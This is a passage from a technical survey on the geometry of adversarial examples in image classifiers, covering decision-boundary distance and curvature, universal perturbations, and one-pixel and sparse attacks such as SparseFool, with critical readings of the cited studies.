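A small change off the data surface presumably doesn't alter a photograph's true label, but a change that crosses the cube in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem may. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) distinguish these cases for binary linear classifiers in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's label without changing the true score, which determines the true label, at all.

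Let the true score be w*·x and the model's score be ŵ·x. A consistent change leaves the true score fixed, so it must be perpendicular to w* and can change the model's score only through ŵ⊥, the part of ŵ perpendicular to w*. A consistent attack with L2 norm at most ε exists exactly when ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|. For an unrestricted attack, the condition weakens to ε‖ŵ‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|.

For example, let w* = (1, 0), ŵ = (0.8, 0.6) and x = (1, 0). The shortest change that reaches the model's boundary has length 0.8 and leads to (0.36, −0.48). The shortest consistent change moves along the second coordinate only and has length 1.33. The shorter change would change the model's prediction without altering the true label, but the deliberately strict definition excludes it because it lowers the true score from 1 to 0.36. Vilucchio and colleagues note that errors under consistent attacks give a lower bound on vulnerability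 to label-preserving changes, and errors under unrestricted attacks give an upper bound.

Even good models can be highly vulnerable when their inputs have many dimensions. Let c be the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w*, and let the d-dimensional inputs be normally distributed with the same variance in every direction and a typical length of 1. The probability that a consistent L2 attack of length at most ε exists is then 2Φ(ε√(d(1 − c²))) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 3,072 and c = 0.9, a change of length 0.1 is enough for 98% of inputs. The probability is zero only if c = 1.

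More data improves the alignment but doesn't make it perfect. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that, for the continuous priors on w* they consider, even the best possible estimate from a fixed number of examples per dimension keeps c below 1. Their measure of error under consistent attacks falls faster than the unrestricted measure as examples are added.

When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a model's vulnerability depends on where its misaligned weights lie. Vilucchio and colleagues compared models with the same overall alignment and found that those with misaligned weights in low-variance directions were more vulnerable. Such weights barely affect the score of a typical input, so they add little to its margin, but an attacker can exploit them fully. This is the linear counterpart of a boundary that runs alongside the data.

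This definition further restricts sparse attackers, because changing one coordinate preserves the true score only if the true rule gives that coordinate no weight. Otherwise the attacker must change at least two coordinates so that their effects on the true score cancel. Nobody can write down the true score for photographs, so researchers rely on human judgement to decide whether a changed image still shows the same thing.

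## Measurements of boundary distance, direction and curvature

Theorems about the distribution of inputs can show that a decision boundary lies near most of them, but not how many directions lead to it or how it curves between those directions. Researchers measure these properties on trained networks. They find a small perturbation that changes the label, then search for more, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones, until the search fails or takes too much computation. They require orthogonality because countless slight variations of any successful perturbation also succeed, and counting those would reveal little about how many distinct directions reach the boundary.

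### A limit on perpendicular directions

A network's loss rises fastest along its gradient. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) starts from a limit on how many mutually perpendicular directions can each produce at least a fraction α of that rise, for a step of the same length.

The fraction for any direction is the cosine of its angle to the gradient. If we scale the gradient to length 1, this cosine is the gradient's component along that direction. By Pythagoras, the squares of the components along any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If k perpendicular directions each have a component of at least α, then kα² ≤ 1, so k is at most 1/α². This limit is reached when the gradient lies along the diagonal of a k-dimensional cube and the directions are its k perpendicular edges, since the cosine of the angle between the diagonal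 and each edge is 1/√k. With α = 0.2, an attacker can have at most 25 perpendicular directions.

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, and let α be the cosine of the angle between a perturbation and the boundary's normal. A perturbation of length ε crosses the boundary if α is at least r/ε, so at most (ε/r)² mutually perpendicular directions can cross it. This limit is 25 directions when ε = 5r and 100 when ε = 10r. The "dimension" of the adversarial region therefore depends on ε as well as on the network. The paper prints the ratio in this bound upside down and describes the dependence backwards, but its proof is sound.

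Mixtures of these directions with positive weights also work because, at the same length, they have at least as large a component along the gradient. Reversing a direction leads away from a flat boundary. The successful changes therefore fill a solid cone, although papers usually call it a subspace.

Tramèr and colleagues built such directions for networks trained on MNIST digits, with an L2 budget of 5. On a fully connected network, they found an average of 44 successful directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. Changes drawn at random from the space these directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found an average of 15 directions, of which 2 transferred. The overlap between models was 15% for this pair, compared with 56% for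 the first.

A flat boundary would not obviously give as many as 44 directions. On a similar network, the average distance to the boundary along the gradient was 1.64, and a flat boundary at that distance would give about (5/1.64)², or 9. Averaging explains some of the gap, since the count depends on the inverse square of the distance and a few images very close to a boundary can raise it a lot. The method also clipped pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after adding each change, which alters the direction of the change. Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 digits and found that no two clipped directions were still exactly perpendicular. The network did misclassify the images, but 44 may overstate the number of independent directions.

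A stricter search, restricted to the linear region containing the original image, found an average of 2.6 directions. Most successful directions must therefore pass through several linear pieces of the network before the label changes, and the slopes stay similar enough across these pieces for the linear construction to work.

They also ran a sparse version on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by 1,000 yes-or-no features. Changes to groups that share no features are automatically perpendicular. They found an average of 42 such groups, each with at most ten features, that could change the label, and 22 of these also worked on a second network. Flipping ten features at random did not reduce accuracy. A sparse attacker may therefore have dozens of separate options on the same input, though nobody checked that the altered apps would behave as before.

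To see why changes transfer, Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between two networks' boundaries along the same line. For two ordinary digit networks, the average gap in the gradient direction was 0.32, much less than the 1.64 from the image to the first boundary, so a change that slightly overshoots the first boundary will usually cross the second. They also prevented transfer between a linear and a quadratic model by adding to the digits a two-pixel mark that only the quadratic model could use. Both models remained easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one did not fool the other.

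### Fifty directions around each photograph

Tramèr and colleagues spread their directions evenly around the gradient. Paiton and colleagues first took the shortest change they could find, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, then the shortest one perpendicular to both. On a single flat boundary, this greedy search would succeed only once, because the first direction is normal to the boundary and every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to the boundary. A classifier with ten classes and entirely flat boundaries has nine boundaries around any one class, so an exact search would stop after at most nine directions.

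They ran the search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, using two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. An optimiser minimised the L2 length of each change while keeping pixel values in range, the image misclassified and the new direction perpendicular to all earlier ones. They stopped the search at 50 directions, which it reached for every image.

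Their appendix lists accuracy at several lengths along the first ten directions. Dividing those figures by each network's normal accuracy shows how many of the 100 images had changed label.

| L2 length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
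| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, the boundary was typically just over 0.1 away in the first direction and less than 0.25 away in the tenth. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, alters each by about one brightness step. The distance grew fastest over the first few directions, and the changes needed to reach the boundary were still hard to see at the fiftieth. With adversarial training, they became noticeable at around the twentieth.

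One flat boundary could produce these numbers only if the search overestimated the shortest distance by more than half. If mutually perpendicular directions cross a plane at distances t₁, t₂ and so on, the same use of Pythagoras shows that the plane's distance r must satisfy (r/t₁)² + (r/t₂)² + … ≤ 1. If the first crossing is at 0.1 and the next nine are within 0.25, r can be at most 0.064. Nine separate planes could account for the first nine directions, but a reasonably accurate search could not find 50 such directions with only nine planes. The boundary near these images must bend, or have creases, over very short distances.

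The boundary could still have been farther away between the chosen directions than along them. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within each subspace and located the boundary along each one. The distances rose smoothly as they added dimensions. In a few cases the boundary was much farther away between two chosen directions than along either, and this happened less after adversarial training. For one image, they reported an average distance of 0.093 across random directions in a 50-dimensional subspace.

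This check excludes directions along which the boundary lay outside the permitted pixel range. In some subspaces, that removed up to 60% of the sample for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is probably farther away along the excluded directions, which would make the average distance over the rest too low. The sampling supports the existence of a broad, connected set of successful directions, but not the stronger claim that the boundary is close throughout the subspace.

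As with any attack, the distances are upper bounds on the true distances to the boundary. Choosing directions greedily can also miss a larger set, so at least 50 perpendicular directions exist at these lengths.

The effect was weaker on MNIST digits, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of images. With the ordinary network, a change of length 2 altered about 98% of labels along the first direction but only 5% along the tenth. Most digit pixels are already black or white, which leaves less room to change them, and 90% of sampled directions in six-dimensional subspaces led outside the valid pixel range. The slow growth with dimension has therefore been shown only for small colour photographs, and nobody has repeated this search at ImageNet size.

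Adversarial training increased the distances much more than the choice of architecture did. According to the abstract, both distances and curvatures fell, but in the results only the curvatures did. Adversarial training also made the nearby wrong labels more varied for eight of the ten classes on ResNet-50 and six on WideResNet-70. Tramèr and colleagues had found that it barely displaced the boundary of a digit network, and that the average gap between networks grew only from 0.32 to 0.63. The larger distances in the later networks, which had much stronger training, show that this was not a general limit.

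### How the boundary bends

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, computed all the principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used two convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN). Most curvatures were close to zero, and a few were clearly positive or negative. The negative ones, where the boundary bends away from the image, outweighed the positive ones.

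Trained networks have much flatter decision boundaries than untrained ones might suggest. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) analyses networks with random weights and concludes that boundary curvature can grow exponentially with depth.

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at the boundary points they had found along the first ten adversarial directions around 50 images. They also found both positive and negative curvature at every point, with a negative average for ordinary networks. Curvature was much more extreme within the subspaces spanned by these directions than within random subspaces. Part of this difference is expected because random subspaces dilute strong bends. Average curvature was also higher at boundary points between an image and its adversarial examples than at those between two test images. Adversarial training made the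 boundary flatter at both kinds of point, though the difference was barely visible in random subspaces.

The average curvature is negative, even though 50 directions all lead to a nearby boundary. A boundary that wrapped around the image like a shell would have positive curvature. One possible explanation for both results is that the boundary has many shallow bulges, where regions with wrong labels extend towards the image from different sides.

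The curvature results for the CIFAR-10 networks appear only in plots, while the distances also appear in tables. For the larger architecture, the curvature results cover only ten images. Paiton and colleagues dispute the older curvature numbers. They tested the earlier formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature equals one divided by the radius, and found errors of several orders of magnitude. Their criticism is fair for a projection formula printed in the 2017 study by Fawzi and colleagues, because that formula is correct only if the gradient has length 1. Fawzi and colleagues may well have scaled the gradient in practice.

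The formula in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* is more accurate than the test suggests. Its average error always equals the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions, which is what one spurious zero among otherwise correct values would produce. This error hardly matters in 3,072 dimensions. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed correct values for their own cases, and both sets of measurements show curvature that is strong in some directions and close to zero in most.

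The decision boundary of an ordinary ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) measures how much such a boundary bends by the angle between neighbouring pieces. Any finite curvature value for such a network depends on the distance between the points where the researcher compares slopes.

### Shared directions and universal perturbations

The boundary curves most in similar directions from one image to another. In the 2017 study, Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions around 100 training images and extracted 200 directions that best represented them. Near 1,000 unseen images, the boundary was far more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. Noise confined to the 200 directions also caused many more errors than noise perpendicular to them.

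They then measured how much of an adversarial change lies in this 200-dimensional subspace. The part inside the subspace had 0.64 of the change's full length for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN, compared with 0.25 for random noise and about 0.10 for the difference between two images. If the boundary were flat, an attacker restricted to this subspace would need a change about 1.6 times as long as the distance to the boundary on LeNet, rather than the 3.9 times expected in a random subspace of the same size. But squaring the adversarial values shows that the subspace contains only about 40% of the squared length, so these directions don't contain the whole vulnerability.

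Shared directions let one change alter the labels of many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such a change by going through training images one at a time. Whenever the current change failed on an image, they added the shortest extra step that would alter its label, then reduced the total if it exceeded a size limit. With an L∞ limit of 10 brightness steps out of 255, a single change altered the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. A change made for one network altered 39% to 74% of labels on another.

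*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem for each of two competing explanations of universal perturbations. In the first, the boundary near each image is flat, but the normals at different images lie close to one subspace of dimension m. A random direction in that subspace typically has a cosine of about 1/√m with any given normal, so a perturbation around √m times the distance to the boundary will often cross it. Random noise in the full d-dimensional input space needs to be around √d times that distance. The theorem lets the attacker either add or subtract the perturbation, because one that pushes images of one class across a flat boundary pushes images of the opposite class away from it.

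The guarantee is fairly loose. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is 9, and the theorem shows that a perturbation 9.9 times as long as the distance to the boundary changes the output for half the inputs. Changing it for 90% requires 49 times that distance, which is hardly better than noise on a small photograph. For deep networks, m is larger than the number of classes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the flat model can't fully explain the small perturbations they found.

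In the second explanation, the boundary bends towards most images along the same few directions. For example, if the boundary is a sphere of radius R and an image lies inside it at distance r from the surface, a path at right angles to the shortest one reaches the boundary after √(2Rr − r²). This is about 4.4r when R = 10r, whereas the same path would never reach a flat boundary. If the boundary bends this way around most images along a common direction, one step along that direction, forwards or backwards, changes most labels.

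The theorem extends this to random vectors in a subspace of dimension m. If the boundary distance is 1 and the boundary has curvature at least κ along most directions in the subspace, there is a universal perturbation of length roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ. For κ = 0.1 and m = 100, the full formula gives a length of 5.6 boundary distances with a failure rate of 10%, not counting images where the curvature assumption fails.

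To test the prediction, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 images to find shared directions of positive curvature in LeNet's decision boundary. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of unseen images, at a fifth of the length that random noise would need. Random vectors from the subspace of normals were less effective. The leading curved directions also overlapped between LeNet and NiN, which would help explain why universal patterns transfer between networks.

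Because many such vectors exist, training against some directions in the subspace leaves others available. This also explains why retraining gave limited protection in the 2016 paper. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on images altered with ten universal patterns, then computed a new pattern for it. The success rate fell only from 94% to 76%.

This is good evidence that shared curvature predicts universal perturbations, but it doesn't isolate curvature as the cause. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that a curved boundary isn't necessarily easier to attack than a flat one, because vulnerability depends on distance to the boundary, and that in neural networks the curved directions happen to be the vulnerable ones. Dohmatob and colleagues instead explain universal perturbations through aligned gradients, citing earlier work in which the single strongest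 direction among the gradients was itself a very effective perturbation across several models and datasets. A decisive experiment would compare directions with equal gradient components but different curvatures. On current evidence, both mechanisms probably contribute.

### Which directions the boundary is close in

The vulnerable directions are similar across images, so they presumably reflect something about the data or the task. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) relates the distance to the boundary in a given direction to whether that direction helps distinguish the classes. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) develops the same framework and concludes that deep networks strongly tend to ignore features that don't discriminate between classes. Adversarial training uses this tendency to make networks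 more robust.

In the earlier example with classes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a network that ignores the second coordinate has its boundary at distance 1 along the first coordinate and infinitely far away along the second. A short distance to the boundary would then indicate a feature that the network uses. This conflicts with the idea that training leaves the boundary uncontrolled in off-surface directions. Both accounts could be partly right, since a network may ignore most directions that don't help it classify but remain sensitive to a few.

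Several studies report that the perturbations for different images overlap. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) stacked the perturbations for many images into one matrix and found that its singular values fell quickly, so a few directions accounted for most of the perturbations. The singular values fell more slowly for an adversarially trained MNIST network.

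Liu and colleagues reported in 2026 that perturbations have low-rank structure and are more concentrated after adversarial training. This need not contradict the previous result, because it describes the pattern within each perturbation rather than the directions that images share. They treated each colour channel of an image as a matrix of pixel rows and columns and measured how much an attack changed its singular values. Perturbations can each have low rank in this sense without belonging to any small shared subspace. For example, a change to one pixel always has rank one, yet one-pixel changes at every position together span the entire input space.

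### Are adversarial examples isolated pockets?

The measurements are strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. On CIFAR-10, every image had at least 50 perpendicular directions that led to a wrong label, and many mixtures of those directions also did. Neither result would occur if each adversarial example sat in its own tiny pocket.

The 2017 study by Fawzi and colleagues looked for paths between pairs of images that CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, gave the same label, such that the label stayed the same along the whole path. They started with a straight line. If its midpoint had a different label, they moved it to the nearest point with the shared label, then repeated the procedure on each half. In 1,000 of the pairs, one image was an ordinary photograph and the other was an adversarial example from a different class. They found a path for every one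 of these pairs. The study covered only one network and checked only sampled points along each segment, so it could have missed brief changes of label. Still, the result suggests that an adversarial example belongs to the same large region as real images of the class it is mistaken for.

Szegedy and colleagues were right that random sampling almost never finds adversarial examples. Suppose a flat boundary is at distance r from an image with 3,072 coordinates, and the attacker may move 5r. By the limit above, as many as 25 mutually perpendicular directions can succeed. Yet a random direction succeeds only if its cosine with the normal is at least 0.2, which happens less than once in 10²⁸ draws. "Pocket" is still the wrong word, because a large connected region can also have very low probability under random noise.

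### Does the curvature meet the theorem's condition?

When m is 1% of d, the √(d/m) theorem requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. Ordinary ReLU networks don't meet this condition because their boundaries are made of flat pieces that meet at creases. A ball on the narrower side of a crease can't touch it, however small the ball is, so the strict curvature there is infinite. The VGG networks whose measured ratios agreed well with the √(d/m) law also fail the condition.

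The condition would probably still fail if the creases were smoothed. If a boundary at distance r from an image satisfied it, a ball of radius 500r containing the image would fit on the image's side of that boundary, touching it only at the nearest point. An attacker moving at right angles to the shortest path would stay inside the ball for about 32r. For a typical image on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, that distance is 3.2, equivalent to changing every coordinate by about 15 brightness steps. The search by Paiton and colleagues found its tenth adversarial direction within 0.5 for all 100 images, and the change along its fiftieth was still hard to see. Some of those directions lead to different wrong labels and so cross different boundaries, but nine wrong labels can't account for 50 directions unless the search was badly inaccurate.

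The condition therefore almost certainly fails near real images. The law it guarantees still holds well in random subspaces, where the effects of a few strong bends in the boundary largely average out.

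## Attacks that change one or a few pixels

An attacker who chooses which pixels to change can look for the few sensitive directions, of which a random subspace contains only a small component. In the extreme case, the attacker changes only one pixel, which on a 32 by 32 colour photograph means searching 1,024 three-dimensional subspaces, one for each pixel.

### The one-pixel attack of 2017

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) measured how often changing one pixel is enough to fool a network. An earlier local search by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan started with one-pixel changes but went on to alter about 30 pixels.

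The attack needs only the network's output probabilities. It uses differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidates by combining them. Each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. Each round creates 400 new ones, each by adding half the difference between two random candidates to a third. (The paper prints a sum instead of a difference, presumably by mistake.) A new candidate replaces its predecessor if it gives the target label a higher probability. The search ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if the target label's probability passes 50%.

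Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their best-known success rates come from Kaggle's version of the test set, which contains blurred, rotated, clipped and otherwise altered images. The sample they attacked also included images the networks already misclassified. In a second experiment, they attacked only correctly classified images from the original test set.

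| | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy before the attack, Kaggle experiment | 86.9% | 87.7% | 85.5% |
| One-pixel success, Kaggle images | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Random-search success, Kaggle images | 49.7% | 41.7% | 15.6% |
| One-pixel success, correctly classified original images | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |

The last row better shows how vulnerable ordinary photographs are. Misclassified images explain only a small part of the gap. If AllConv was wrong on 13% of the Kaggle images and all of those counted as successes, the success rate on the rest would still be about 64%. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the original images. They also modified two of the networks slightly for the second experiment.

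Producing a label chosen in advance was much harder. Changing one pixel achieved this in 17% to 23% of attempts on the Kaggle images and 4% to 6% on the original images. Some images were much more vulnerable than others, and changing a single pixel could move one picture of a dog into any of the other nine classes.

The random baseline repeatedly changed a random pixel to a random colour. The paper reports 100 attempts per image, but also reports that both searches used 80,000 evaluations. If the first figure is right, pixels that change the label are common on many images, since 100 random attempts found one for about half the AllConv sample. VGG16 seems different, because the directed search succeeded four times as often as the random one.

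The success rate on Kaggle images rose to 86.5% with three pixels and was 86.3% with five. A five-pixel limit still allows every three-pixel change, so the true rate for a given network can't fall. Either the search did worse with five pixels or the results come from different networks. The paper's text attributes both results to AllConv, but the table's caption attributes the five-pixel result to Network in Network.

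On ImageNet, the attack's reported success rate against AlexNet was 16.04% of 150 images, or about 24 images. With so few images, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way. The search also used the same number of evaluations as on CIFAR-10 to cover 50 times as many pixel positions, so it may have missed many successful pixels.

Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, examined 32 studies published between 2017 and 2026 and found that most relied on differential evolution, often with few datasets and inconsistent measures of success. They write in the abstract that one pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification". The original one-pixel experiments don't support "reliably", since the search failed on about two-thirds or more of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. When it succeeded on these images, the average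 confidence in the wrong label was 54% to 60%.

### Sparse but not short

Su and colleagues argue that the accumulation of many small changes "might not be necessary" to explain why images are sensitive to small perturbations, because changing one pixel can be enough. They treat a one-pixel change as small, but it is small only by some measures.

The average change to the chosen pixel was 123 out of 255 in each colour channel on AllConv, 133 on Network in Network, 145 on VGG16 and 158 on AlexNet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AllConv figure is 0.48, and changes that average 0.48 across three channels have a Euclidean length of at least √3 × 0.48 ≈ 0.84. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues suggest that the decision boundary of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is typically little more than 0.1 from the image. A one-pixel change is therefore roughly eight times as long as a good dense change, although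 it alters three coordinates instead of thousands.

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to explain why changes too faint to notice can alter a label. Small effects adding up across many pixels is still the natural explanation for this, even if one large change can also alter the label.

The two kinds of attack can even cross the same flat boundary. If the boundary is 0.1 away, a one-pixel change of length 0.84 crosses it when the cosine between the change and the boundary's normal is at least 0.12. At that minimum, the pixel accounts for about 1.4% of the normal's squared length, which is 14 or 15 times an average pixel's share. For a one-pixel attack to succeed, the network's sensitivity must therefore be somewhat uneven, but it can still be spread over nearly every pixel.

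### How many coordinates a linear score requires

Suppose a classifier has a linear score s(x) = w·x + b, and an attacker must shift this score by |s(x)| to change the label. Each coordinate can move a distance rᵢ in the direction that helps the attacker before it reaches 0 or 1. Moving it that far shifts the score by cᵢ = |wᵢ|rᵢ, and the shifts from different coordinates add up.

The attacker sorts these contributions from largest to smallest and needs the smallest k for which

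c₍₁₎ + c₍₂₎ + … + c₍ₖ₎ ≥ |s(x)|.

No other set of k coordinates can do better, because no k contributions have a larger total than the k largest. If the limit is on the number of pixels changed, the attacker adds the contributions of each pixel's three colour channels before sorting.

The number of coordinates a sparse attacker must change depends on how quickly their contributions fall off. The earlier dense attack changes each of 3,072 coordinates by 8/255, which shifts the score by 96.4 times the average absolute weight. The table gives the number of coordinates needed to match that shift if each can move through its full range.

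| Distribution of the weights | Coordinates needed |
|---|---|
| All the same size | 97 |
| Normal | About 27 |
| Laplace (more very large and very small weights) | About 16 |
| i-th largest weight proportional to 1/√i | 6 |
| i-th largest weight proportional to 1/i | 1 |

In the last row, the largest weight is only about 12% of the total, but one coordinate is enough because the dense attacker uses 3.1% of each coordinate's range and so gains 3.1% of the total. A successful one-pixel attack on a linear score is the limiting case of accumulation, in which one large term is enough.

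Real networks depart from this model when a pixel changes by its full range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures how adding each pixel to an attack changes the correct label's lead over its closest rival, and compares that change with the one the gradient predicts. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.10 to 0.28 across nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, −0.09 on an ordinary network, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks.

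The effects of separate pixels still nearly add up. When the attack swapped one changed pixel for another, the effect was close to the sum of the effects of removing the first and adding the second, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. This supports adding up the pixels' contributions, but not calculating each contribution as |wᵢ|rᵢ. These measurements come from partly completed attacks, which may already have used the pixels with the most predictable effects, so the gradient could be more informative at the original image.

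### Neighbouring pixels

In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) traced the effect of changing one pixel through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the activations for the original and altered images at each convolutional layer. The difference began as a small spot and spread in deeper layers. In one successful attack, the changed pixel strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

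Convolution inevitably spreads the effect of a changed pixel to some extent, since each unit combines inputs from a small area and units in later layers combine larger areas. This spreading doesn't explain why some attacks succeed. In one failed attack the difference in activations faded almost completely, but in others it grew as strong as in a successful attack. One of these lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, and another only from 100% to 99%. The average size of the difference at each layer was very similar for 318 successful attacks and 682 failed ones. Whether the label changes depends on how the altered activations affect the competing scores, which can't be determined from the size of the difference.

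In their second experiment, they took each successful attack and applied the same colour change to one of the eight pixels adjacent to the attacked one, and separately to one pixel chosen at random from the image.

| Network | Original attack | Same change, adjacent pixel | Same change, random pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59% of images | 33.1% | 4.9% |
| ResNet | 33% of images | 31.3% | 3.1% |

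The last two columns are percentages of the successful attacks. Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerability lies in receptive fields, the areas of the image that feed particular units, rather than in single pixels. This fits both the tenfold advantage of neighbouring pixels on the ResNet and the earlier evidence that gradients favour smooth patterns. They also say that nearby pixels are "equally vulnerable", which goes too far because about two-thirds of the attacks on neighbouring pixels failed.

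Even the low success rate for random pixels means that many other pixels would also work. On average, 3.1% of a CIFAR-10 image's remaining pixels is about 32 pixels, or 33 counting the original one. Changes to different pixels are mutually perpendicular, and 33 such changes can all cross a flat boundary if each is at least √33 ≈ 5.7 times as long as the distance to the boundary. One-pixel changes are long enough for that, so these results don't require a boundary that bends around the image.

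### SparseFool and the flat approximation

Differential evolution is slow because it ignores the shape of the boundary. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, designed an attack that assumes the boundary is nearly flat close to the image. It works as follows:

1. An L2 attack called DeepFool finds a nearby boundary point.
2. The difference between the gradients of the two tied scores gives the normal w at that point, and with it a plane that approximates the boundary.
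3. The attack moves the coordinate with the largest |wᵢ| towards the plane. If the coordinate reaches the limit of its range first, the attack leaves it there and moves the one with the next largest weight.
4. When the image reaches the plane, the attack checks the real label. If the label hasn't changed, it finds a new plane from the current point and repeats the process.

Step 3 minimises the L1 length of the change instead of the number of coordinates changed. Modas and colleagues do this because minimising the number is computationally intractable in general. For a single plane, however, the sorting rule above finds the minimum number exactly, and minimising the L1 length can give a different answer. Suppose one coordinate has weight 1 but can move only 0.1, another has weight 0.5 and can move 1, and the score must shift by 0.5. Moving the second coordinate by 1 is enough, with an L1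 length of 1. SparseFool would instead move the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8, which reduces the L1 length to 0.9 but changes two coordinates.

Limits on valid pixel values matter far more to a sparse attack than to a dense one. An L1 version of DeepFool without these limits fooled VGG-16 on almost every ImageNet photograph by changing 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19. When Modas and colleagues clipped the results to valid colours, the success rate fell to 13%. SparseFool applies the limits from the start and fooled four ImageNet networks 100% of the time by changing 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels, or about 90 pixels for VGG-16. Changing the same number of randomly selected values to black or white extremes succeeded only 10% to 18% of the time.

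This success rate shows that the normal at a nearby boundary point helps identify which pixels matter. It is weaker evidence that the boundary is flat, because the attack checks the label and corrects its plane as often as necessary. A single plane was often not enough, and Modas and colleagues describe the boundaries as only "locally flat". On CIFAR-10, they also got better results by aiming for a plane three times as far away as the estimated boundary.

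Another SparseFool experiment suggests where the flat approximation breaks down. The experiment capped how far each value could move, and the number of changed pixels hardly fell once the cap passed about 25 out of 255. If the boundary were flat, raising the cap from there to the full range would give a typical coordinate about five times as much room, so a fifth as many coordinates or fewer should suffice. Either large changes have less effect than the slope predicts, or SparseFool uses them poorly. The low correlations for full pixel changes point to the first explanation, though they come from other networks.

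Sparse attacks also test flatness over much longer distances than dense ones. Changing one pixel can move the image by as much as √3 ≈ 1.7, and changing 20 pixels can move it by up to 7.7, while a dense change of about 0.1 is often enough to change the predicted class.

### Why an L1 budget doesn't ensure sparsity

Zhong and Liu (2024) argue in *Sparse-PGD* against using an L1 budget as a substitute for a limit on the number of changed pixels. The substitute looks convenient because the best L1 attack on a linear score changes only one coordinate when pixel values are unbounded. However, they cite evidence that stronger L1 attacks find non-sparse changes that earlier, sparser attacks missed, and that these changes make adversarial training within an L1 budget unstable.

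Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this by capping how far any coordinate could move. They ran three L1 attacks on standard networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, 18 combinations in all. In every case, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the uncapped success rate, and in some cases 2/255 was enough. The median share preserved was 97%, but this is close to 95% partly because they selected the tightest cap that kept at least 95%.

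On CIFAR-10 the total L1 budget was 4. An attacker limited to 32/255 per coordinate has to change at least 32 coordinates to use it all, and one limited to 2/255 has to change at least 510. The attacks succeed nearly as often when they spread the budget over many small changes as when they concentrate it. If the score were linear, spreading the budget would noticeably lower the success rate unless the largest weights were similar in size or the budget was large. On a real network, spreading might also make little difference because large changes to a coordinate lose their effect.

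Changing the norm has a gradual effect. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) varied p between 1 and 2 on convolutional networks and vision transformers, and found the best compromise between concentrated and smooth changes at p of about 1.3 to 1.5. Its measures describe how unevenly a change is distributed and largely disregard tiny changes, so they can't replace a count of changed pixels. If pixel values have no limits, the best attack on a linear score for any p above 1 changes every coordinate with a nonzero weight.

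### Searching over pixels directly

More recent attacks try to minimise or limit the L0 count itself. The difficulty is that the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a coordinate changes, so it has no useful slope. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces it with a smooth function of the change δ,

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ).

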